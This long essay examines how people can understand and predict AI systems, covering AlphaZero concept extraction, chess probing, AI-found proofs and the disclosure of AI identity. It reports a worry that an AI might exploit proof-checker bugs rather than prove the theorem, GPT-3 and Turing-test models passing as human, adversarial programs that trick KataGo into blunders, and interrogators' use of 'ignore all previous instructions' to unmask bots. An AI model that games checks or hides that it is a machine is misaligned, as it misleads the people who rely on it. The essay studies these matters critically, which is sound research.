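Here z⁺ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ for those after t moves of a rejected one. Multiplying them by v gives each position a score for how strongly it shows the candidate concept, and the score must be at least as high in the preferred line at every step. If the third activation were always higher there, for instance, a v that picked out only that activation would do. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the size of v keeps the concept simple. (Read literally, the formula also allows a v made up entirely of zeros, so a working version has to exclude that.)

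This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that if no small change can improve a solution, it is the best one overall. Computers can reliably solve such problems even for a layer with 16,384 activations, like one of the two that Schut and colleagues searched. They chose layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games did.

Most of the directions they found were useless or represented familiar ideas, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each candidate, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the direction fitted AlphaZero's choice of line. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. To separate the effect of the concept from that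 of general practice, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each direction from the patterns of activity produced by AlphaZero's games, and separately from those produced by human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the directions that had passed the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both. A grandmaster may already know a concept that counts as novel here, because players can understand ideas that rarely show up in human games.

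### Teaching four grandmasters

To test whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe any of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

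| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The fourth grandmaster's reported gain of 6 percentage points would fit 7 of 16 better.) Together, the grandmasters went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

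In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was that Black's pawn had moved one square, but this left Black's king more exposed. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost.

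Someone who barely plays chess can follow the outline of this explanation but could not find such a plan. The grandmasters, by contrast, got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, although nobody could say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactical threats for long-term goals, but they admit their descriptions may not capture its full depth. One player called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural".

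The results are encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group. Some of the new puzzles may have been easier. AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general rather than to understand the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas, but they present the study only as a proof of concept. A good test would have been to have a second group study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

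The study also had no lay participants. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they thought only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn these concepts, and they suggest that others may need a different kind of teaching. An amateur shown the same examples would probably see only odd moves. Laypeople are more likely to benefit indirectly, once experts have learned an idea and can explain it more simply. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits move 37 with opening up new strategies to the people who play and study Go.

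### Concepts that fade in deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, are less optimistic about finding concepts that people and chess programs share. They studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It is a transformer, like most language models.

Lomasov and colleagues probed a chess network for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, their best probe detected well-defined concepts with about 80 to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65%, where chance is 50%. They conclude that the network represents chess in a human-like way in its early layers but in an increasingly alien way in later ones.

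Many of McGrath and colleagues' probes also stopped improving or got worse in later layers, so the two studies partly agree. But a lower score only means that a probe can no longer recover the concept. The last layers have to produce a move, and they may drop information the network has already used. Lomasov and colleagues also had at most 1,500 labelled positions from standard chess, far fewer than McGrath and colleagues. Their most flexible probe did worst, scoring 62% on one concept where a simpler probe scored 84%. With enough examples it should have done at least as well, so a lack of data may explain some of the low scores.

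A network that relies more on its deeper layers isn't necessarily playing in an inhuman way, since imitating stronger humans also depends more on those layers. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and has an adjustable skill setting. Litman switched off each of 128 components in turn and measured how much this changed the network's score for a move. When the setting was raised from 700 to 2500 Elo, the components that mattered most were on average deeper in the network. For moves that attack the king and queen at the same time, their average depth increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers in the eight-layer network.

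### Strong programs that lose to weak opponents

Lomasov and colleagues' network has a weakness that matters more to someone deciding how far to trust it. It is rated about 2750 at ordinary chess but plays closer to amateur level at Chess960, which has the same strategic principles but starts the back-row pieces in a random order. Human grandmasters can't use their memorised openings in Chess960 either, yet nobody would expect them to play like amateurs.

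The best Go programs have lost to weak opponents on an ordinary board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that learned to beat KataGo, a leading Go program, through unusual play. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), such programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although human amateurs can easily beat them. They win by causing KataGo to make serious blunders. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

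KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the trick program, and the trick program beats KataGo. As in rock-paper-scissors, no single ranking fits all three results. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments judged ChatGPT by one level of ability, and people who judge a player the same way would not expect these results.

KataGo's developer added examples of the unusual play to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this helped but did not solve the problem. A new variant of the trick won 65% of its games against a retrained KataGo. After further training, another variant won 56%, even when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions per move. Both rates are lower than those against the original KataGo, so the defence probably made such tricks harder to find. People can easily handle the positions that caused the trouble. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*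 (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the grandmaster study, cites research suggesting that AlphaZero may have weaknesses too.

A program's wins show how well it plays against the kind of opponent it has faced. A program that learns by self-play has mostly faced versions of itself, so it may have had little practice in positions that neither side would normally create. KataGo can therefore beat professionals who play normally and still mishandle a position that a weaker player could handle. This matters more outside games, for example in fraud detection, because fraudsters have a strong incentive to look for the system's weaknesses.

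### Proofs that people can check but not follow

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, such as Lean. It does not need to understand the argument to do this. Mathematics is therefore one field where people can be sure a superhuman system is right without understanding why.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable version. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, this was because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had guided the overall approach but did not yet fully understand all of the mathematics.

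The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks. Experts confirmed that a statement already in Mathlib correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

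The proof checkers could have had bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless someone told it to. Even so, Breitner had written a checker that is mathematically proven never to accept a false proof, and the communities used it here.

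Only the first check requires knowing number theory. Someone has to understand the question well enough to see that the formal statement expresses it, but nobody has to understand the answer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides the programs needed to repeat the other checks.

Following the proof is much harder. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, and put this one last. The other two, about the equations of fluid flow, came with papers that people could read, although one still needed a proper write-up. By 25 November, researchers at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines. This version also passed the checks, but a shorter formal proof isn't necessarily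 one that people can follow. Rubinstein used AI models to write a guide for people, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from earlier the same month, shows that people can come to understand a proof found by AI. The conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. A research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof, which also has a Lean certificate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have worked through the proof and understood it.

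*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use. The two used to go together because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated proof without first seeing some of the ideas that made it work. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a certified answer is not yet a real solution. This seems too strong for people who only need to know whether a theorem is true, since they can now rely on the certified answer. It is more convincing for mathematicians who want to use the proof's ideas on other problems.

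People can also follow an argument that turns out to be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, written without AI. Torres recounts that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Torres also describes an AI-generated proof that came in a readable version and a formal one. Three researchers found that the two did not correspond, so someone who followed the readable version would have been following an argument that the computer had never checked. Similarly, a chatbot's explanation can be plausible without describing how the chatbot reached its answer.

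*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations" of mathematics, much as they do for new proofs. This could also help laypeople. Most of them can't follow the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture any better than the 17 million lines, but they can ask someone who has understood it for a simpler account. They would need such an account even more for a mortgage decision or a medical recommendation, because nobody has stated exactly what would make the answer correct, so a computer can't certify it.

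## Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

People who question a chatbot's reasons, or ask an expert to explain a computer's proof, already know that a machine produced what they are asking about. On the phone or in an online forum, people may not know that they are dealing with a machine.

### The Duplex demonstration and Google's promise

On 8 May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented Duplex at the company's annual developer conference. Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) reports that the audience heard Duplex speak to a hair salon receptionist and a restaurant employee. The audience cheered. According to Fortune (2018), the people who answered the phone apparently did not know they were talking to a machine.

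The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying", objecting that Duplex did not say it was a bot and that the added "ummm" and "aaah", in Tufekci's view, served to deceive the listener. An announcement at the start of the call would resolve the first objection, but it would resolve the second only if the sounds did not mislead people who knew that a machine was making them.

Two days after the demonstration, Google replied that it was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in" and had shown only an early version. It did not explain to BuzzFeed News how the disclosure would work, and Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* reports that the company was still "experimenting with the right approach". Fortune welcomed the promise but found it worrying that Google had not thought to include disclosure in the demonstration.

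By Google's own account, it has kept the promise. In July 2025 it introduced a search feature that phones businesses for users. According to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*, Google says each call begins with an announcement that an automated system is calling on behalf of a user. Later that year, Google (2025) described a version for American users that asks local shops whether they have a product in stock and offer any discounts. Blake (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait*, also lists requests for opening hours and service quotes. Gemini's calls identify themselves as automated too.

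### A bot with an ordinary username

In autumn 2020, a Reddit user called "thegentlemetre" spent more than a week posting answers written by GPT-3 on AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million members. Many were harmless, and the most popular was a story about people living in elevator shafts. But the bot also answered a question for people who had once been suicidal. *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (The Next Web, 2020) quotes the reply, in which the bot credited its parents, teachers and friends with keeping it alive. The reply received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt responses.

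The Reddit bot was discovered because it posted about once a minute. One user asked how anybody could write so many long, thoughtful posts so quickly. Philip Winston, a software engineer, looked into it and recognised the style of GPT-3. According to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, he found the writing itself convincing. Another user noticed a resemblance to Philosopher AI, an app that used GPT-3 to answer questions, and one of the comments contained the label "Phil. AI:". The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that the text came from the app and blocked the bot, but hundreds of its comments stayed online.

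Papagni and Koeszegi contrast this bot with Philosopher AI. Both relied on the same language model, but people who used the app knew from the start that they were questioning a machine, while the readers on Reddit did not. Some of the app's users enjoyed asking it about its own code.

How much this mattered depended on the comment. A story about elevator shafts is just as entertaining if a machine wrote it. But readers valued the reply about suicide mainly because it seemed to come from someone who had been through the experience, and no such person existed. They had good reason to feel deceived even if they found nothing wrong with the advice.

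### Two kinds of deception

The philosopher John Danaher (2020) describes deception as the use of signals to give a false impression, usually to the deceiver's advantage. He distinguishes two ways a machine can deceive people about itself. In superficial state deception, the machine signals a capacity or inner state that it doesn't have. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity that it does have.

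The Reddit comment about supportive parents is a clear case of superficial state deception. Duplex's "hmm" is less clear, because it sometimes did coincide with slower processing. It would be hidden state deception if a household robot turned its head away as if to give someone privacy but kept filming through a second camera. Danaher considers this kind more dangerous.

An announcement that a call is automated corrects the most important superficial false impression, that the caller is human, but it does not protect anyone from the system's hidden capacities. A restaurant employee who hears it still doesn't know whether the system is recording the call or what the company will do with the recording.

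### Revealing the trick beforehand

Papagni and Koeszegi think that designers may, and often should, give machines human-like cues, provided that people learn they are dealing with a machine before the interaction begins. They argue that an artificial agent can't itself be a deceiver because it has no real intentions, but the people behind it can use it to deceive. Companies and designers therefore have a duty to inform users.

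Papagni and Koeszegi borrow a comparison from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who likens such machines to a magic performance that designer and audience create together. Coeckelbergh holds that the designers must ultimately reveal the trick, and Papagni and Koeszegi want them to reveal it before the show. A person who knows that the caller is a machine can still talk to it as if it had intentions, and can switch to treating it as a mechanism if it malfunctions. Someone who thinks the caller is human has no reason to make that switch.

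On this view, Google could have kept every "uh" in Duplex's speech as long as Duplex announced that it was a machine. Other researchers are stricter and regard any imitation of feelings or intentions as deceptive, because it encourages people to believe that the machine has them. Still others think that robots need some deception to fit into social life. Papagni and Koeszegi are unsure whether a machine should use phrases such as "I care", even after it has identified itself.

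Their argument works well for beliefs about what the caller is, but less well for expectations about what it will do, because human-like cues can keep shaping those expectations after the announcement. Suppose an automated caller identifies itself, then says "um" after a restaurant employee offers a table at nine. The employee may still hear reluctance and offer an earlier time, even though the "um" only covered a delay. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, everyone knew that "Morgan" was an AI, yet people over-adopted it more often than when the same system was called "black box".

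People who know they are dealing with a machine are free to correct such impressions, as Papagni and Koeszegi could answer, but they first have to notice that an impression needs correcting, and a fluent voice gives them little reason to doubt it. Joe McNamee of the research group EU DisinfoLab makes a similar criticism of labels on AI-generated content, as Tech Policy Press reports. He argues that such content can influence people even after they learn that AI made it.

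### The uncanny valley

Papagni and Koeszegi use the uncanny valley, an idea from the roboticist Masahiro Mori, to show why people should know in advance that they are dealing with a machine. People tend to like robots more the more human-like they are, but only up to a point. A robot that looks almost human can seem eerie, which appears as a sudden dip on a graph of liking against human-likeness.

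One explanation for the eeriness is that the robot breaks an expectation. Burcu Urgen and colleagues (2018) studied an android that looked human enough in a still picture for viewers to expect human movement, but it moved mechanically. Ayse Saygin and colleagues (2012) monitored people's brain activity while they watched videos of a person, an android and an obviously mechanical robot, and also linked the eeriness to a mismatch between how the android looked and how it moved.

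In a 2009 study by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, people met a similar android face to face and knew from the start that it was artificial. Papagni and Koeszegi attribute the different reports of uncanniness to this knowledge. They argue that people who already know they are looking at a machine have no illusion that it is human, and so cannot lose one.

This explanation is plausible, but comparing these studies cannot establish it, because watching a video differs from sitting opposite a robot in many ways besides what people know. A better test would be to show the same video to two groups and tell only one of them beforehand that the figure is an android. The informed group might still find the movement disturbing, since a human-looking face could lead them to expect human movement even though they know the figure is an android.

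The comparison with phone calls is also imperfect, because the listener can't see the caller. But a pleasant voice that suddenly repeats the same sentence three times can cause a similar break. A person who hears this without warning has to reinterpret the whole conversation. Knowing in advance that the caller is a machine would at least make the failure easier to understand.

### Whether people can tell for themselves

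Disclosure would matter less if people could easily recognise machines. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested whether they can, using a procedure that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants, 126 American psychology students and 158 people from an online recruitment service, played 1,023 games that counted towards the results.

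Every language model had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some were also told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online participants |
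|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators who could not tell the difference would choose the machine as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 over the actual human much more often than that when it had its persona, and far less often when it did not. How human a system seems therefore depends a good deal on what its operator tells it to do, so an operator who wants to avoid confusion has some control over this.

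Neither interrogators' knowledge of language models nor how often they used chatbots consistently predicted their accuracy. They made small talk in 61% of the games. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a witness's lack of knowledge, since a witness who didn't know something that any AI should know was often a person.

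The test was short and used only text, so it did not directly measure whether people can recognize a machine by its voice. But the task was in one respect easier than in everyday life, because the interrogators knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to find it. An employee who answers the phone in a busy restaurant has no human caller for comparison and no reason to say anything bizarre. The tested models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are more capable. Relying on people to detect a machine that is trying to pass as human would be unwise.

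### What disclosure does to trust, cooperation and purchases

Companies have a financial reason not to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, who received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%.

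Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script as with customers who didn't know. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later in the conversation and among customers who had used AI before. Since many more people have used AI by now, the effect may be smaller today.

Lower sales hurt the company but not necessarily the customers, some of whom may have been better off without the product. The finding about late disclosure also conflicts with Papagni and Koeszegi's advice to tell people beforehand that they are dealing with a machine. A company that waits until the customer is interested may sell more because the customer made up their mind under a false impression.

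Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found that both sides did worse when people knew they were dealing with a machine. Nearly 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Their partner was either a person or a computer program, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, which it was. When people believed that the program was human, they cooperated with it more than with human partners. This advantage disappeared when they knew it was a program. People's distrust lasted throughout the game, even though the program cooperated.

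This result is harder to dismiss than the lost sales, because mutual cooperation would have left both players with more. Truthfully telling people that their partner was a machine led them to expect less of it than they should have, which is a case of underreliance. They could have corrected their expectations by looking at the program's record, but the label seems to have influenced them more.

Disclosure can help when a machine fails. Nika Mozafari and colleagues (2022) studied how people respond to customer service chatbots. If the service was very important to customers, learning that the agent was a chatbot reduced their trust and made them less likely to stay with the company. But if the chatbot failed to solve the problem, customers were more likely to stay if they had known it was a chatbot, presumably because they would have expected more from a person. This fits Papagni and Koeszegi's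 view that broken expectations do damage, and supports it more directly than the studies of androids do.

These experiments measured how much people bought, cooperated or trusted, so none of them shows that disclosure makes people better at judging when to rely on a machine. A label that lowers trust in good and bad systems alike will protect people from the bad ones but also discourage them from using the good ones. To help customers tell the two apart, the announcement would have to include some information about how well the system works.

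### The law in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. According to The DPO Centre, the amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not delay this duty. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period was for machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and it ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

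The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the duty, though only the Court of Justice can settle what the law means. On the phone, the system should say explicitly at the start that it is an AI. A distinctive tone is not enough by itself, nor is a vague word such as "assistant" or a sentence in the terms and conditions. The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused. So in Europe a system should answer honestly when asked directly, unlike the models in Jones and Bergen's test, which were instructed to pass as human.

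Providers may skip the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one, and a realistic human voice makes the exception harder to claim. The exception would cover a coding tool available only to professional developers, but not a chatbot on a public help desk.

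One notice at the start is usually enough. The guidelines recommend reminders where people are more likely to be misled or to become attached, as with financial or health advice and AI companions. They also warn against too many reminders, because people stop noticing messages they see all the time.

The rules would be harder to apply to a bot like thegentlemetre. The guidelines list social network bots among the systems that must identify themselves, but the duty falls on the provider. Private individuals who use AI for non-professional purposes are not liable as deployers. Philosopher AI's developer had apparently not authorised the bot. Whoever connected it to Reddit might count as the provider of a new system or only as a private user, and the authorities would first have to find that person.

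A California law that took effect in July 2019 is narrower. It forbids people to use a bot online to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. The law would probably not have covered the Reddit bot, which was not used to sell anything or, as far as anyone knows, to campaign for anyone. It may not cover ordinary phone calls like those Duplex made either, because it concerns online communication.

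A second Californian law, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. If a reasonable user could mistake one for a person, the operator must say clearly that it is not human. During a long conversation, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors of this at least every three hours.

These laws mainly affect companies that intend to comply. Kumar, Braud and colleagues (2020) warned in *Trustworthy AI in the Age of Pervasive Computing and Big Data* that voices like Duplex's could be used for phone scams. Scammers will not disclose that the caller is a machine. Disclosure rules may even make such scams slightly more convincing, if people come to assume that a caller who doesn't mention being a machine is human.

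### When an agent calls for someone else

Most discussions of disclosure are about customers who talk to a company's chatbot and can take their business elsewhere. When a customer's personal agent phones a business, the person who needs the disclosure is the employee who answers.

Market pressure will not protect the employee. If announcing that the caller is a machine makes people curt or leads them to hang up, the agent's user gets fewer bookings and may prefer an agent that doesn't disclose it. The employee can't reward a more honest product by buying it. TechSpot notes that a business can opt out of Google's calls in its profile settings, but the owner makes that decision, and the setting applies only to Google.

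The Commission's guidelines cover agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider can't tell whether it will deal with a person, the provider should design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to do so. Exchanges between machines are exempt, so two agents could book a table without disclosing that they are artificial.

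The second part of the disclosure may be awkward for users. Someone who books a table has to give a name anyway, but someone whose agent phones several pharmacies about a sensitive medicine may not want every pharmacy to know who is asking. Google's announcement refers to calling for "a user", and it is unclear whether such a general phrase meets the Commission's standard.

An employee who knows that the caller is Gemini, and whom it is calling for, still has to guess what it can agree to. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) describes a restaurant that has nothing free at seven but can offer half past seven. Whether Gemini may accept depends on instructions that the user approved before the call and that the employee can't see. If the restaurant wants a deposit, the user has to take over, because Gemini cannot pay or give out a card number over the phone.

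A sentence such as "I can accept any time between seven and eight, but I can't pay a deposit" would help the employee predict the rest of the call far better than the words "automated system" do. It would be easy to understand and, unlike an "um", would accurately show what the machine can do. Sharing this information does the user little harm when the agent is booking a table. But when the agent is collecting quotes from plumbers, the most useful thing it could tell them is the highest price it may accept, which the user has good reason to keep secret.

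## Design choices and the conflicts between them

Designers can make a system easier to understand in many ways, such as having a booking agent announce what it can agree to. But a measure that helps people predict one thing can make something else harder to predict, or make the system worse at its job.

### Switching between agent and mechanism

Papagni and Koeszegi recommend designing systems so that users can switch between treating them as agents with goals and treating them as mechanisms. People often slip into treating a system as an agent without noticing, so the system should signal when treating it as a mechanism would serve them better, for instance by describing a malfunction in mechanical terms.

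Suppose a user asks an AI agent to phone a restaurant and book a table at seven. The employee says "seven is fine", but the kitchen is noisy and the speech recognition software transcribes this as "eleven is fine". The agent accepts and puts eleven o'clock in the user's calendar.

If the agent reports a possible fault, such as a noisy line and an uncertain transcript, the user will probably phone the restaurant and learn that the table is booked for seven o'clock. They can also expect similar trouble on other noisy lines, but not when the agent books through a website. If the agent instead reports a choice, such as taking eleven o'clock because it was the best time available, the user will conclude that the restaurant was full at seven. They might then tell the agent never to book a table after nine, so the next time it misheard "seven" as "eleven", it would turn down the table they wanted.

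Reporting a fault isn't always better. If the agent chose eleven o'clock deliberately, because the user once asked for a late table, a message about a noisy line would only lead the user to try again and get the same result. The guideline therefore works only if the system can distinguish its faults from its choices. Speech recognition software can often estimate how likely it is to have recognised a word correctly, so a low estimate could trigger the warning here. A language model that gets a sum wrong is a harder case, because nothing has broken, and the model's own explanation of the error would not be reliable.

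Papagni and Koeszegi report no experiment on whether such messages improve users' predictions. The idea is sensible, but a badly chosen message could be worse for users than no message.

### Descriptions of what a system can do

Before people hand over a task, they need to know whether the system can do it. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, developed a way to describe what a system can do in terms users already know. They worked with programs that play simple video games. In one game, the hero has to defeat a monster, pick up a key and escape through a door. The program acts through keystrokes, but users can learn very little from a list of keystrokes about what the program can achieve.

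The method starts from a vocabulary of terms such as "next to", "alive" and "has the key". It records the program playing and looks for changes that these terms can describe, such as the monster no longer being alive. Each type of change becomes a candidate capability. To find out what the capability depends on, the method places the program in simulated situations and tests whether it can make the same change. The result is a conditional statement, such as "if the hero is next to a living monster, the hero can defeat it".

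Verma and colleagues then gave one group descriptions of the keystrokes and another group descriptions of six capabilities. Each of five questions showed two pictures of the game, and participants chose which of five sequences would lead from the first to the second. Among the 84 people whose answers counted, those with the capability descriptions were faster on all five questions and more accurate.

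The people given larger steps also had the easier task, since "defeat the monster, then fetch the key" is much shorter than the keystrokes it stands for. The result shows that people reason better in larger steps, but not that they could foresee which of several possible plans the program would choose. The method also needs three things that an assistant that phones restaurants lacks: a simulator, the ability to observe everything relevant, and a world in which the same action always has the same effect.

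The conditional form would still be useful for such an assistant. A layperson can learn when to rely on it from "If the restaurant doesn't ask for a deposit, the agent can book a table", but not from "books restaurants for you".

Another approach is to let people find out what a system does by adjusting it. In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), 22 pairs of people played a game in which an AI moved a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The players had to get the cart past a series of gates. They could influence the cart only by moving and resizing two circles on the screen, and nobody explained what the circles did. One player saw the gates and the other controlled the circles, so they had to talk to each other. Higher levels added slopes, wind and bumps.

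After half an hour, 14 of the 22 pairs were playing well, and 20 of the 22 players at the controls had worked out how to steer the cart. They had learned how the AI would respond to them without learning anything about its design. This worked because they saw the effect of every adjustment immediately, and if the pole fell, they only had to restart. Someone adjusting the settings of an agent that pays bills might not learn of a mistake for weeks.

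Boulard and colleagues had told half of the pairs beforehand that an AI was controlling the cart. Of the 22 people in those pairs, 15 later said they had forgotten this while playing. Forgetting did them no harm here, but it suggests that people may soon forget a disclosure made at the start.

### Published descriptions of intended behaviour

Nobody can list everything a general-purpose chatbot can do, but its developer can publish how it is supposed to behave. OpenAI does this in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says a core reason for the document is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it.

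OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement for situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values on which the company now bases its guidance: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) comments that few people would object to any of these values, but that they often conflict. Because of these conflicts, readers can predict little about a model's behaviour from the list alone.

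The Spec also ranks instructions. OpenAI sets boundaries that nobody else can override. Developers who build products on the model can give instructions within those boundaries, and users' instructions rank below theirs. Some of OpenAI's principles are only defaults that a user can switch off. In the revision, for example, OpenAI moved the principle of controlling and reporting side effects from the highest level to the user level. A reader who knows a principle but not its level can easily overestimate how strictly the model will follow it. Even someone who knew the whole document couldn't fully predict how a shop's chatbot would behave, because they wouldn't normally see the shop's instructions.

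### One angry email under rules and under judgement

Suppose a user writes a furious reply to their boss and tells an AI agent to send it. If the agent follows the rule "send what the user tells you to send", the user knows what will happen. The rule "ask for confirmation before sending any email" is just as predictable and gives the user a moment to reconsider. But it also makes them confirm every routine email, and they may soon start clicking without reading.

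OpenAI discusses a similar email in a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes. The model can point out that the user might regret sending it and help them think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made. A user can predict from this that the agent won't secretly withhold or soften the email, but not which emails will prompt a warning. The agent might warn them about a blunt message that is normal in their office and send a polite but disastrous one without comment.

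An agent's judgement is harder to predict when the user is away. If it is clearing an inbox overnight, there is nobody to warn. Mowshowitz reports that the model should check with users when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection. That would favour waiting until morning, but a user who wanted the inbox empty by then may be annoyed.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue than OpenAI's principles do, as Mowshowitz notes. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic acknowledged that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but it generally preferred to cultivate good judgement. Laypeople may still find a character easier to work with than a rule book. Anyone can imagine what a considerate colleague would do with the angry email, so the concept is available and compact. It is less certain that the concept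 is also aligned, because considerate colleagues disagree about when to speak up. Thinking of Claude as a colleague also doesn't prepare people for mistakes that a colleague would never make.

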